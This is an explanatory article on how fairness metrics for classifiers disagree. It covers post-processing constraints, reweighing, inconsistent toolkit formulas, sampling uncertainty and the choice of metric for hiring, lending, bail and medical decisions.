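*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tests one mitigation method on different problems. The method, from Fairlearn, sets a separate cut-off for each group without retraining the model. The study applied it in eight evaluations, on subjects ranging from criminal justice to farm loans, first to equalise selection rates and then, separately, to equalise true and false positive rates.

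On American medical expenditure data, the first constraint cut the gap in selection rates of a logistic regression model by 81%, from 0.069 to 0.013, while the second cut the gap in true and false positive rates by only 12%, from 0.034 to 0.030. For a gradient boosting model that predicted students' maths results, the first constraint cut the gap in selection rates by only 9%, and the second cut the gap in true and false positive rates by 64%. Someone who tested only the first constraint would therefore have found the method successful on the medical data and nearly useless on the student data, and someone who tested only the second would have found the opposite.

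Each constraint produced a different set of decisions, so these percentages don't show that a single model looked fair on one metric and unfair on another. The medical result is also less striking in absolute terms, because the gap in true and false positive rates was already small.

In Lending Club, a dataset of American consumer loans, the model predicts default, so being flagged is the unfavourable outcome. Before the constraint, a gradient boosting model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.778 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.973, close to parity. But the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. If the lender refused everyone the model flagged, it would turn away about ten times as many low-income borrowers as before, despite treating them almost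 the same as the richest.

Other metrics give different results for the same model. The largest gap in flagging rates between income quarters was only 0.024 before the intervention and 0.018 after it, so by that measure there was little unfairness to begin with. If the richest and poorest quarters were the furthest apart, the original model flagged about 3.8% of the poorest borrowers and 1.4% of the richest. The disparate impact ratio, which counts unflagged borrowers as approved, would then be about 0.98 before any intervention.

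The study's main recommendation is to check how large the gap in selection rates is before using the constraint. The constraint narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05. The advice seems sensible, but whether a gap looks large depends on the metric. For the Lending Club model, the difference in flagging rates suggests leaving the model alone, while the ratio suggests that it urgently needs correction.

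The constraint may not have caused the jump in flagged borrowers. The original models used the standard cut-off of a 50% chance of default, whereas the mitigation method chose cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy. Because defaults are fairly rare, maximising balanced accuracy usually means flagging many more people, even without a fairness constraint. The study did not include a model that maximised balanced accuracy without a constraint, so it cannot separate the two causes. The example still shows that a ratio can reach parity while a model flags many more people in every group.

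On COMPAS, the conclusion depended on which defendants the metric included. The study measured the gap between the most and least selected of six racial groups, but the test data had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 people removed only these eight of the 1,235 defendants.

| Model | Gap before and after, all groups | Gap before and after, larger groups only |
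|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| Random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |

The constraint seems to have harmed two of the three models when all groups were included, but it helped all three when only the larger groups were counted. The figures 0.857, 0.714 and 0.571 are six, five and four sevenths, which suggests that the seven Asian defendants determined them. Counting only the larger groups also reversed the result for two models that predicted income from American census data. It raised the number of successes among the 14 cases with large gaps from 9 to 13.

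The last exception, a random forest trained on the student data, had a different cause. The study had chosen the cut-offs on the forest's training records, which it had memorised almost perfectly. When the cut-offs came from separate records, the gap fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363. The eight evaluations rest on only seven independent sources, because two use the same law school data.

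### Does the Theil index move with the others?

Reweighing is a useful test because several teams have tried it and it targets only differences between groups. Majumder and colleagues report the median values before and after reweighing for three datasets.

| Dataset | Disparate impact ratio | Statistical parity difference | Average odds difference | Theil index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.432 → 0.890 | −0.264 → −0.049 | −0.252 → −0.018 | 0.268 → 0.263 |
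| Heart disease | 0.314 → 0.435 | −0.356 → −0.289 | −0.162 → −0.060 | 0.132 → 0.140 |
| German Credit | 0.836 → 1.00 | −0.164 → 0 | −0.221 → 0 | 0.083 → 0.073 |

The three group metrics improved on every dataset. The Theil index barely changed on COMPAS, got slightly worse on the heart disease data and improved on German Credit.

All four metrics improved on German Credit because reweighing brought the model closer to approving everyone. The original model approved 94.5% of applicants, and after reweighing it approved 97.5%. Approving everyone would make the group metrics perfect and, since 30% of the people in this dataset are bad credit risks, give a Theil index of 0.058.

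Majumder and colleagues conclude that researchers can reasonably leave out the Theil index and similar measures because they are insensitive. But they measured sensitivity by how much a metric varied between random splits of the same dataset, and a metric that varies little between splits may have less random error. The index also ranged from 0.083 on German Credit to 0.268 on COMPAS, so it does respond to how often and in what way a model is wrong. A better reason to leave it out would be that a study only examines differences between groups.

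In Moldovan's experiments, the Theil index moved in the same direction as the statistical parity difference in 16 of the 22 cases and in the opposite direction in the other 6. This comparison is rough, because some methods use their own type of model and the study reports only one baseline for each dataset.

Much of the agreement seems to come from indiscriminate lending, as it did on German Credit. Only 5.7% of the Romanian borrowers defaulted, so approving every applicant would give a Theil index of 0.019. The disparate impact remover had the same index, and its balanced accuracy of 50.7% was barely above the 50% that approving everyone would give. Its disparate impact and statistical parity difference imply that it approved about 97% of older applicants. Reweighing preserved most of the model's ability to tell good borrowers from bad ones, but the Theil index rose slightly, from 0.290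 to 0.303. The reweighed model approved only about 70% of older applicants, although over 94% of all borrowers repaid, and wrongful refusals raise the index steeply.

On German Credit, a method called calibrated equalized odds produced the opposite conflict. It worsened the statistical parity difference from −0.256 to −0.474 and the average odds difference from −0.195 to −0.483, but improved the Theil index from 0.255 to 0.115. Approval rates calculated from the reported ratios and differences rose from about 62% to 91% among older applicants and from about 37% to 43% among younger ones. The invented bank's Model 4 shows the same pattern.

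The metrics can also disagree when several debiasing methods are combined. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested 9 methods individually and in 50 combinations of two or three, using logistic regression on four datasets. It measured seven gaps between groups, including the statistical parity difference but not the disparate impact ratio or the average odds difference. The share of gaps smaller than one percentage point rose from 2% with no debiasing to 12% with three methods combined, while the average Theil index got worse.

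The models also made more mistakes. In Ghai and colleagues' results, the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, fell from 69% to 61% for the privileged group and from 63% to 49% for the unprivileged group. Among models with three interventions, those with lower F1 scores tended to have a worse Theil index (correlation −0.28), while the statistical parity difference had almost no relationship with the F1 score (−0.06). This fits the formulas, since only the Theil index depends directly on the number of mistakes.

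Smaller gaps also sometimes came with worse treatment. On Adult, the false negative rate is the share of people with high incomes whom the model wrongly predicts to have low ones. Thirteen interventions narrowed the gap in this rate between men and women, but in 10 of those cases the rate rose for men, women or both.

The experiment also measured consistency, which is whether people with similar records get the same prediction. Consistency improved slightly while the Theil index got worse. Both usually count as measures of individual fairness, so the same method could appear to improve or damage individual fairness depending on which measure is used.

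In one study, the Theil index seems to agree with the average odds difference but not with the other two metrics. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* applied reweighing to five types of model on Adult and COMPAS. Fairness improved only slightly for most of them. For decision trees, the study reports that reweighing eliminated bias as measured by the average odds difference, the equal opportunity difference and the Theil index, but not as measured by the statistical parity difference or the disparate impact ratio.

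A perfect model would produce the same pattern, but perfect predictions are not realistic for new cases on either dataset. Decision trees can, however, memorise their training records. If the index really was close to 0, the trees were most likely making predictions on those same records, and reweighing may have had little to do with the result.

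## How much of the disagreement comes from formulas, small groups and cut-offs?

Two teams can evaluate the same model with a metric of the same name and get different numbers if they use different formulas, test the model on different people or set different cut-offs for approval. Such differences don't show whether two ideas of fairness conflict. It is unclear what share of the disagreements in published research comes from these three causes, but any one of them can reverse a conclusion about the bank's models.

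### One name, several formulas

In AIF360, the average odds difference keeps the signs of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate. AIF360 now calls the version with absolute values "average odds error", but Suleymanov and colleagues report it as the average odds difference. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for the Jurity toolkit, gives a third formula. It subtracts group 2's false positive rate from group 1's, but group 1's true positive rate from group 2's, which reverses the sign of one gap.

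| Formula for the average odds difference | Model 1 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs kept (AIF360) | −0.083 | 0 |
| Absolute values (Suleymanov and colleagues) | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| One sign reversed (Fidelity, with the unprivileged group as group 1) | 0 | 0.20 |

Fidelity's formula reverses one sign in AIF360's, so it gives the gap in balanced accuracy between the groups. By Fidelity's formula, Model 1 is perfectly fair and Model 5 is far from it, the opposite of AIF360's result.

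Inconsistent documentation could cause such a reversal. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* (2025) introduces the metric as a comparison of false positive and false negative rates, but then gives formulas for the false positive and true positive rates. A gap in false negative rates is the gap in true positive rates with the opposite sign, so a developer who followed the introduction without changing any signs would get Fidelity's formula. IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* is also inconsistent about the statistical parity difference. Its formula subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, but the explanation beside it treats a negative result as a benefit to the unprivileged group. A reader who trusted the explanation would conclude that Model 1, at −0.20, favours unprivileged applicants.

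A toolkit's documentation and code can also differ. TransparentAI's documentation describes the average odds difference with absolute values, but its code keeps the signs. A user would therefore get 0 for Model 5 instead of the 0.20 that the description implies. Users can quickly find out what a toolkit calculates by running it on a few invented decisions, like Model 5's, for which they already know the right answer.

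The disparate impact ratio has more versions still.

| Calculation | Parity | Model 1 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged rate / privileged rate | 1 | 0.667 | 0.857 |
| Privileged rate / unprivileged rate | 1 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 1 minus the smaller of the ratio and its inverse | 0 | 0.333 | 0.143 |

Suleymanov and colleagues use the last version. Oracle's *Source code for guardian_ai.fairness.metrics.model* inverts any ratio below 1, so the result is always 1 or more. Neither version shows which group does better. If the bank approved 40% of privileged and 60% of unprivileged applicants, it would get the same scores as with Model 1.

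Holistic AI's *Binary Classification*, a user guide, labels the privileged group "a" and the unprivileged group "b" and divides b's rate by a's. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.metrics._classification* divides a's rate by b's, so a user who follows the guide's labels gets 1.50 for Model 1 instead of 0.667. The code correctly uses selection rates. The guide's text also describes selection rates, but its formula mistakenly divides true positives by all positive predictions, which gives the share of borrowers who repay. With that formula, Model 1 would pass the 80 per cent rule with a ratio of 0.90, and Model 5 would fail with 0.58.

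Oracle's "Theil index" is only the between-group part of the index. Model 1 therefore scores 0 instead of 0.139, and Model 2 replaces Model 5 as the worst of the bank's five models. The score can also be 0 even when groups have different distributions of errors, although Oracle describes the metric as a comparison of errors between groups in which 0 means that the distributions are the same. If a model makes 5 false positives and 5 false negatives in one group of 100 people, and 20 of each in another group of 100, the average benefit is 1 in both groups and the score is 0, although the second group has four times as many errors.

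Mixing metrics where higher is better with metrics where lower is better can distort even a measure of disagreement. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a "Fairness Disagreement Index" and reports high disagreement in face recognition. But the groups were based on the first letter of people's names, so they don't represent any demographic difference. In the paper's main table, accuracy and both error rates rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst, but the printed formula gives a disagreement of 0.91 because high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate lowers the result to 0.02.

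### How precise is a gap?

Model 1's selection rates come from 100 applicants in each group, and another 100 would probably have given slightly different rates. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that a measured gap is therefore an estimate and cites work in which ordinary sampling variation reversed conclusions about fairness.

A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. If analysts repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With u and p as the selection rates and n as the number of people in each group, an approximate interval for the difference is

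(u − p) ± 1.96 × √[u(1 − u)/n + p(1 − p)/n]

For the ratio, the usual method is to calculate an interval for its logarithm and then convert the two ends back:

ln(u/p) ± 1.96 × √[(1 − u)/(n × u) + (1 − p)/(n × p)]

The next table applies both to Model 1's selection rates of 40% and 60%.

| People per group | Statistical parity difference (−0.20) | Disparate impact ratio (0.667) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.45 to +0.05 | 0.39 to 1.13 |
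| 100 | −0.34 to −0.06 | 0.50 to 0.89 |
| 1,000 | −0.24 to −0.16 | 0.61 to 0.73 |

With 30 people per group, the true ratio could be as low as 0.39 or slightly above parity. With 100 per group, the interval excludes parity but still includes ratios above 0.8, and only the largest sample shows clearly that the model fails the 80 per cent rule. The average odds difference is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.03 for Model 1 at 100 people per group.

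Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove that an interval of this kind for the statistical parity difference is reliable in large samples. If either group has fewer than 30 approvals or fewer than 30 rejections, they use a Bayesian method instead. This method first treats every selection rate as equally likely, then updates on the observed decisions and simulates the range of gaps that remain plausible. With 30 people per group, it gives an interval of roughly −0.42 to +0.05 for Model 1, close to the simpler interval.

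Some groups are too small for any test to detect discrimination against them. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 90% of people overall, rejecting every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members. At that size, a group treated like everyone else has about a 2.5% chance of having all its members rejected. If the model rejects half of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections for the result to be significant.

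A test that finds no significant gap in a small group is weak evidence of fairness. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers gave a group a selection rate 15 percentage points too low. Their method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. They recommend treating an undetected gap in a small group as an open question. An auditor can collect more data, combine groups, or look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

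Software can make uncertainty easier to report. For example, the R package *fairmetrics*, by Gao, Smith and colleagues, provides confidence intervals along with its fairness metrics.

### Why more groups make a model look less fair

Studies with more than two groups need a rule for combining the results, and that rule can matter more than the choice between a ratio and a difference.

Suppose the bank approves 60% of applicants in each of four groups and 40% in a fifth. The largest gap is 0.20. Comparing only two groups gives 0.20 if the fifth group is one of them and 0 otherwise. Oracle's default compares every pair and reports the average, which is 0.08 here because only four of the ten pairs include the fifth group. Ferrara and colleagues discuss another approach, which multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. With this method, a gap of 0.50 for a group that makes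 up 2% of the population counts as only 0.01.

The largest gap has the opposite problem, because it tends to exaggerate unfairness when groups are small. By chance, some groups will have a higher selection rate in the sample than in reality, and others a lower one. Comparing the highest and lowest rates tends to select the groups whose rates chance has shifted most. If the bank gave everyone the same 50% chance of a loan, the true gap would be 0. But with 30 people per group, the largest observed gap would average about 0.10 for two groups, 0.21 for five and 0.28 for ten. Even with 1,000 people in each of ten groups, it would average about 0.05.

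In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found this upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and a generalized entropy index calculated from group rates. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. The bias grew with the number of groups, since each group was smaller. An analyst could therefore conclude that a model is less fair by language than by age only because the data include more languages than age groups. The average absolute odds difference has a similar bias even with two groups, since chance gaps in opposite directions can't cancel.

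For one of the measures, the variance of the group rates, Lum and colleagues derive the exact size of the exaggeration:

expected variance in the sample = true variance + average sampling variance of the group rates

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. Bootstrapped confidence intervals need a second correction, because bootstrapping repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, and each new sample adds a second round of random error. In simulations where 100 groups had the same true accuracy, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance of 0 when the measure had no correction or only the first. With both corrections, over 99% of the intervals contained it.

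The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on Adult and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups, some of them very small. The differences were statistically significant for both race and age without the correction, but the intervals included zero once it was applied. The model may still treat the groups differently, but the data can't establish that it does. Leaving out the smallest groups is simpler, but then nobody checks how the model treats those people. On COMPAS, leaving them out also reversed the apparent effect of a mitigation method.

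### Can sample size measure bias?

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, turn the problem around and use sample size as the measure of bias. They take two groups' error rates as given and calculate how many people a statistical test would need to detect the difference. The more people it needs, the less biased the model. Their formula is

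N = ½ × [constant / (arcsin √e₁ − arcsin √e₂)]²

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates, and the constant depends on how strict and how sensitive the test is. Changing the constant multiplies every result by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking of models.

The required sample size behaves like a compromise between the ratio and the difference of two error rates. Error rates of 20% and 30% require a sample of 319, while rates of 0% and 10% require only 42, although the difference is the same. Rates of 20% and 40% require 88, while rates of 5% and 10% require 463, although the ratio is the same. Among five face recognition algorithms, one had the largest gap between Asian women and men by the difference in error rates, but the smallest by the ratio and the second smallest by sample size.

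The same formula works for selection rates. The bank would need a sample of about 106 to detect Model 1's gap and about 67 to detect Model 4's, so Model 4 is more biased by this measure, as it is by the statistical parity difference. Counting rejections instead of approvals gives the same result, which is an advantage over the disparate impact ratio. But the measure doesn't remove sampling error, because it treats the estimated rates as exact. The ranking could also change with a different statistical test, and a gap that is easier to detect isn't necessarily more harmful.

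### Pass marks and cut-offs

Many studies judge a result fair or unfair by whether the metric falls within a customary range, usually 0.8 to 1.25 for the disparate impact ratio and −0.1 to 0.1 for statistical parity difference and average odds difference. The lower limit of 0.8 comes from American hiring guidance.

| Metric | Model 3 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.786, fails | 0.857, passes |
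| Statistical parity difference | −0.12, fails | −0.08, passes |
| Average odds difference | 0, passes | 0, passes |
| Average absolute odds difference | 0, passes | 0.20, fails |

Model 5 passes on all three main group metrics, while the more accurate Model 3 fails on two. But Model 3 passes and Model 5 fails on the average absolute odds difference. The Theil index has no equally well-established acceptable range, and TransparentAI's documentation states only that lower is better.

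These verdicts also don't account for sampling error. With 100 applicants per group, the confidence interval for the statistical parity difference is −0.26 to +0.02 for Model 3 and −0.22 to +0.06 for Model 5. Both intervals include values inside and outside the customary range.

Holistic AI and TransparentAI set the upper limit for the ratio at 1.2 instead of 1.25, so whether a model passes can depend on which group's rate is divided by the other's. If a model selects 50% of one group and 41% of another, the ratio is either 0.82, which passes, or 1.22, which fails. An upper limit of 1.25 avoids this because it is the inverse of the lower limit, 0.8.

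Researchers sometimes also apply the limit for one metric to another. Ferrara and colleagues, who want to replace fixed limits with significance tests, cite the four-fifths rule as an example of a limit of 0.2 on the statistical parity difference. But the rule applies to the ratio of selection rates, and a model that selects nobody from the unprivileged group can meet the 0.2 limit on the difference if it selects at most 20% of the privileged group.

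Moving the approval cut-off changes all four metrics, even if the model is not retrained. Suppose Model 1 approves applicants who score above a cut-off, and the bank considers a stricter one and a more lenient one.

| | Strict | Model 1 | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged: true, false positives | 36, 4 | 50, 10 | 57, 23 |
| Unprivileged: true, false positives | 20, 3 | 30, 10 | 37, 28 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.575 | 0.667 | 0.813 |
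| Statistical parity difference | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Average odds difference | −0.075 | −0.083 | −0.067 |
| Theil index | 0.264 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 80% | 71.5% |

As the bank becomes more lenient, the disparate impact ratio and the Theil index improve throughout, while statistical parity difference and average odds difference get worse and then better. With the same scores, the model passes the 80 per cent rule at the lenient cut-off but fails it at the other two. A team that compares two models at only one cut-off each can therefore mistake a difference in leniency for a difference between the models.

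### What a comparable report contains

When a study compares two groups, the most useful figures to publish are the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each group. Readers can use these eight counts to calculate all four metrics in whichever version they prefer, estimate approximate confidence intervals, and check whether the software used the formula they expected.

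The counts alone don't show how researchers obtained them, so a report also has to state:

- which decision counts as favourable, which group counts as privileged, and how the researchers formed, combined or excluded groups
- the exact formula for each metric, including signs and the order of the groups, and the version of the software
- for the Theil index, the benefits, the value of alpha, and whether the result is the total or only the between-group part
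- the cut-off for approval and how the researchers chose it
- whether the predictions are for new cases or for the training records, and how much the results varied if they are averages over several data splits
- for small groups, how large a gap would have to be for the test to have a good chance of detecting it

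## Which metric suits which decision?

Readers can calculate any metric from the published counts, but the bank has to choose one model for lending, and Models 2, 3 and 4 are each best on a different metric. The right metric for that choice depends partly on facts, such as how reliable the repayment records are, and partly on moral judgements, such as whether the gap in repayment rates is itself unjust.

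### Six questions to ask first

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do the true labels record what really matters? | Average odds difference or equal opportunity difference | Disparate impact ratio or statistical parity difference |
| Is the benefit scarce? | Ratios of rates | Differences between rates |
| Does one kind of error do much more harm? | The gap in that error rate alone | Both gaps, published separately |
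| Are the gaps in base rates unjust? | Disparate impact ratio or statistical parity difference | Average odds difference |
| Does a regulator require a particular number? | That number, next to whichever metric guides the design | No constraint |
| Does inequality within groups matter? | Theil index, for policies with similar approval rates | Group metrics are enough |

The answers can conflict. For example, a bank may have excellent repayment records but think the gap in repayment is unjust. Untrustworthy labels matter most, because they make the average odds difference, the equal opportunity difference and the usual Theil index hard to interpret. The other answers only give reasons to prefer one metric to another.

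When loans are scarce, a small gap in error rates can mean a large relative disadvantage, as it can with selection rates. Suppose the bank could make only 20 loans and gave 14 to privileged applicants and 6 to unprivileged ones, all of whom would repay. The true positive rates would be 23% and 15%, a gap of 8 points, but a creditworthy privileged applicant would be about 1.6 times as likely to get a loan as a creditworthy unprivileged one.

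*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds people's perception of the outcome to the considerations, and warns that how an organisation words its aims affects which metric it ends up with.

### Two beliefs about the data

The question about base rates is the hardest because it can't be settled from the data. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on from the measurements used in their place. For example, a university might want students with perseverance but have only a survey score. They then describe two beliefs about how the measurements relate to the qualities.

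The first is "what you see is what you get": the measurements are close to the truth. On this view, a university that treats applicants with similar records similarly also treats similarly able applicants similarly, so the belief supports individual fairness. (Even then, a yes-or-no decision can't be perfectly fair in this sense, because two nearly identical applicants will fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.)

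The other belief, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same qualities, so any large gap in the measurements comes from biased measurement. This belief supports equal outcomes for groups. People can also hold it as a moral position, accepting that the groups differ today but refusing to count differences caused by circumstances outside anyone's control, such as a bad neighbourhood school.

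Acting on either belief does harm if it is false. If the groups really differ, a university that equalises admissions will reject some applicants from one group who are better than some it admits from the other. If the records are biased, treating applicants with similar records alike carries the bias into the decisions. Evidence can sometimes help decide which belief is more plausible. Friedler and colleagues cite research that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, worked differently for African-American students, which weakens the case for taking those scores at face value.

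Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect the two beliefs to group metrics. They object to a model if the gap between groups in its decisions is larger than the gap in the qualities that matter, which they call disparity amplification. If the groups are equal in those qualities, any gap in selection rates is amplification, so the model has to meet statistical parity. If the labels are accurate, the relevant gap is the difference in base rates. A model that satisfies equalized odds can't exceed that gap, because its error rates are the same for both groups, and such errors can only shrink the difference in selection rates.

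By this standard, if the labels are accurate, Model 3's gap of 12 points is acceptable because it is smaller than the 20-point difference in base rates, but Model 4's gap of 22 points is not. Model 1's gap of 20 points matches the difference in base rates, so the model doesn't amplify it, even though it doesn't satisfy equalized odds.

Few people would fully accept either belief, and Yeom and Tschantz also propose a mixed version with a parameter for how biased the data are. If the bank thought that injustice explained half of the gap in repayment, it could justify a 10-point gap in lending. Model 3 would then fail, while Model 5 would pass with a gap of 8 points, despite being wrong about 30% of applicants. Yeom and Tschantz see such tests as a reason to investigate a model and deliberately offer no method for training one to pass.

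### Four decisions

| Decision | Main metric | Companion | What this gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Disparate impact ratio | The same ratio within pay bands and age groups | Any check that the best candidates got through |
| Consumer lending | Average odds difference, published as its two gaps | Disparate impact ratio | Closing the gap that comes from different repayment rates |
| Release before trial | Equal opportunity difference | Statistical parity difference | Risk ratings that mean the same in each group, and some public safety |
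| Medical care | Equal opportunity difference, measured against need | Theil index of the share of need met | Any limit on places that go to people who don't need them |

These are defaults, and different answers to the six questions would change them.

### Hiring

Employers rarely have good labels, because they don't know how rejected candidates would have performed, and managers' ratings of the people they hired may be biased. Jobs are also scarce, and American regulators and courts look at selection rates, so the disparate impact ratio is the natural starting point.

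An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, shows what the disparate impact ratio can measure and where it needs supplementing. Staff use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and the agency did not systematically record what happened after shortlisting, so the audit could not use any metric that needs true labels.

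Overall, men and women did about equally well. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 0.786 times the rate of men, and for women aged 46 to 55 the ratio was 0.77. For non-binary candidates it was 0.295, though this was based on only 285 cases. An employer that published only the overall ratio would have missed these gaps.

The ratio also leaves out people who never enter the process. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but were absent from the data, and a group with no candidates has no selection rate. An auditor therefore also has to compare the pool of candidates with the local workforce.

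Breaking the figures down has its own risks. *Group Fairness Metrics* cites the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one within each programme, because they applied more often to competitive programmes. Equalising the overall rates would have further lowered men's chances within programmes. Whether to use the overall or the within-programme rate depends on why women and men applied to different programmes. The same applies to pay bands in Barcelona, since discrimination may influence which jobs women apply for. Without data on skills, Galdón-Clavell's audit can't establish how much of the mid-salary gap comes from bias.

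New York City's hiring law relies on the ratio too. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls this understandable because an employer can calculate the ratio for a live system without true labels, but says it is misleading if nobody looks further. The city's rules leave open whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In Barcelona, the software handled only two of seven stages, and staff chose the search terms and made the final selection.

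### LinkedIn's choice

LinkedIn uses none of the four metrics as its default. According to *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), the company aims for predictive parity when its AI allocates something scarce, such as places in a recruiter's search results. Predictive parity means that members with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to. When nothing is scarce, as when a member browses job recommendations, every group should get at least a minimum quality of service.

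LinkedIn's main example is a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women, in a field where 20% of qualified people are women. Showing more women would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender. LinkedIn holds that engineers don't know enough about each product's context to make that decision. It therefore designs its models for equal treatment, while product teams pursue equal outcomes separately, for instance by prompting recruiters to widen a search. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes an earlier LinkedIn system that ranked candidates so that the gender mix at the top matched the mix among all qualified candidates. LinkedIn now classes that kind of ranking as a way to pursue equal outcomes.

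The company applied its rule to "People Also Viewed", which recommends profiles to members. Recommending women led to more new connections than recommending men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. The data contained nearly as many women as men, so a shortage of examples didn't explain the gap. The team tried methods that don't use gender when making predictions, but eventually decided to use gender.

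Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that predictive parity can preserve the status quo and even harm underrepresented groups, and call this a conscious choice. A well-qualified member of a group that has rarely used the site may get a low score and remain unseen. They suggest setting aside a small share of sessions, such as 5%, for displaying members whom the model can't yet judge well.

Predictive parity can allow the bank to lend to the two groups at very different rates. Suppose a model gave everyone either an 80% or a 30% chance of repaying, and both scores were accurate in each group. It could give the higher score to 60% of privileged applicants and 20% of unprivileged ones. If the bank lent only to those people, it would satisfy predictive parity but approve 80% of the privileged applicants who would repay and only 40% of the unprivileged applicants who would. Better predictions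 would narrow the 40-point gap in selection rates, and perfect ones would reduce it to 20 points. Yeom and Tschantz prove more generally that predictive parity places no limit on how far a model amplifies a disparity.

Predictive parity suits a company that can observe outcomes for nearly everyone it recommends, which few employers can do. Measuring it also requires knowing which group each person belongs to. LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its American members, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

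### Consumer lending

In lending, repayment is a fairly trustworthy label, though lenders observe it only for people who got a loan. A lender can usually approve everyone who qualifies, and both kinds of error do harm. These conditions favour the average odds difference, with the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate reported separately so that they can't cancel.

With this metric, the bank would replace Model 1 with Model 3. It could also publish the disparate impact ratio to show the remaining gap in lending. A bank that considers the repayment gap unjust would prefer Model 2. But under Model 2 the bank would make 16 loans to unprivileged applicants who will default, four more than under Model 3, so it should first consider how a default would affect those borrowers.

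Applicants may want something more complicated than a single metric. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without expertise in AI to assess a credit-rating model. They chose which characteristics to protect, which metric to use for each and how large a gap to tolerate. They wanted to protect many characteristics that the law does not, used different metrics for different characteristics, and set stricter limits than experts typically do. Some preferred to design their own metric. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the participants' choices are a reason to question the usual practice of applying one metric to every characteristic.

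### Release before trial

When a court uses a risk tool, the worst error for a defendant is being detained when they would not have offended. If release is the favourable outcome, the equal opportunity difference measures how much the rate of this error differs between the two groups. The average odds difference would be a poor choice because it averages two gaps that can cancel each other out.

*Aequitas* (2018), which introduces a toolkit for auditing models, reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. It classes interventions as punitive or assistive, and for punitive ones it recommends comparing how often each group wrongly receives the intervention. Its audit of COMPAS, with a threshold of 0.8, found that on every metric it considered, at least one group was at a disadvantage. A court would therefore probably never find a tool that passes on every metric.

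The labels are the main weakness because they record arrests, and Yeom and Tschantz note that black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same crime. A bail tool can instead predict missed court dates, which courts record themselves. The statistical parity difference is a useful addition because it needs no labels and shows how much more often the court detains people from one group than from the other.

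What the court gives up is predictive parity, the property that COMPAS's developer defended, and, on Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates, some public safety.

### Medical care

The choice of label can matter more than the choice of metric. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra support. It used the cost of their care as a proxy for their need for care, so fewer black patients got the support they needed. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have an average odds difference of 0 when measured against costs, but would still fail to select some patients in need.

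Once a hospital can measure need directly, equal selection rates are the wrong goal if one group is sicker. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in one group and 15 of 100 in another need a programme with 30 places. Giving 15 places to each group would reach everyone in need in the healthier group but only half of those in the sicker one. Giving 20 places to the sicker group and 10 to the other would reach two thirds of those in need in each group, so the equal opportunity difference would be 0. Rodolfa and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for programmes with limited places.

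The equal opportunity difference does not count places that go to people who don't need them, and it gives a patient who barely qualifies the same weight as one who is gravely ill. A second metric has to measure severity of need.

### When the Theil index helps

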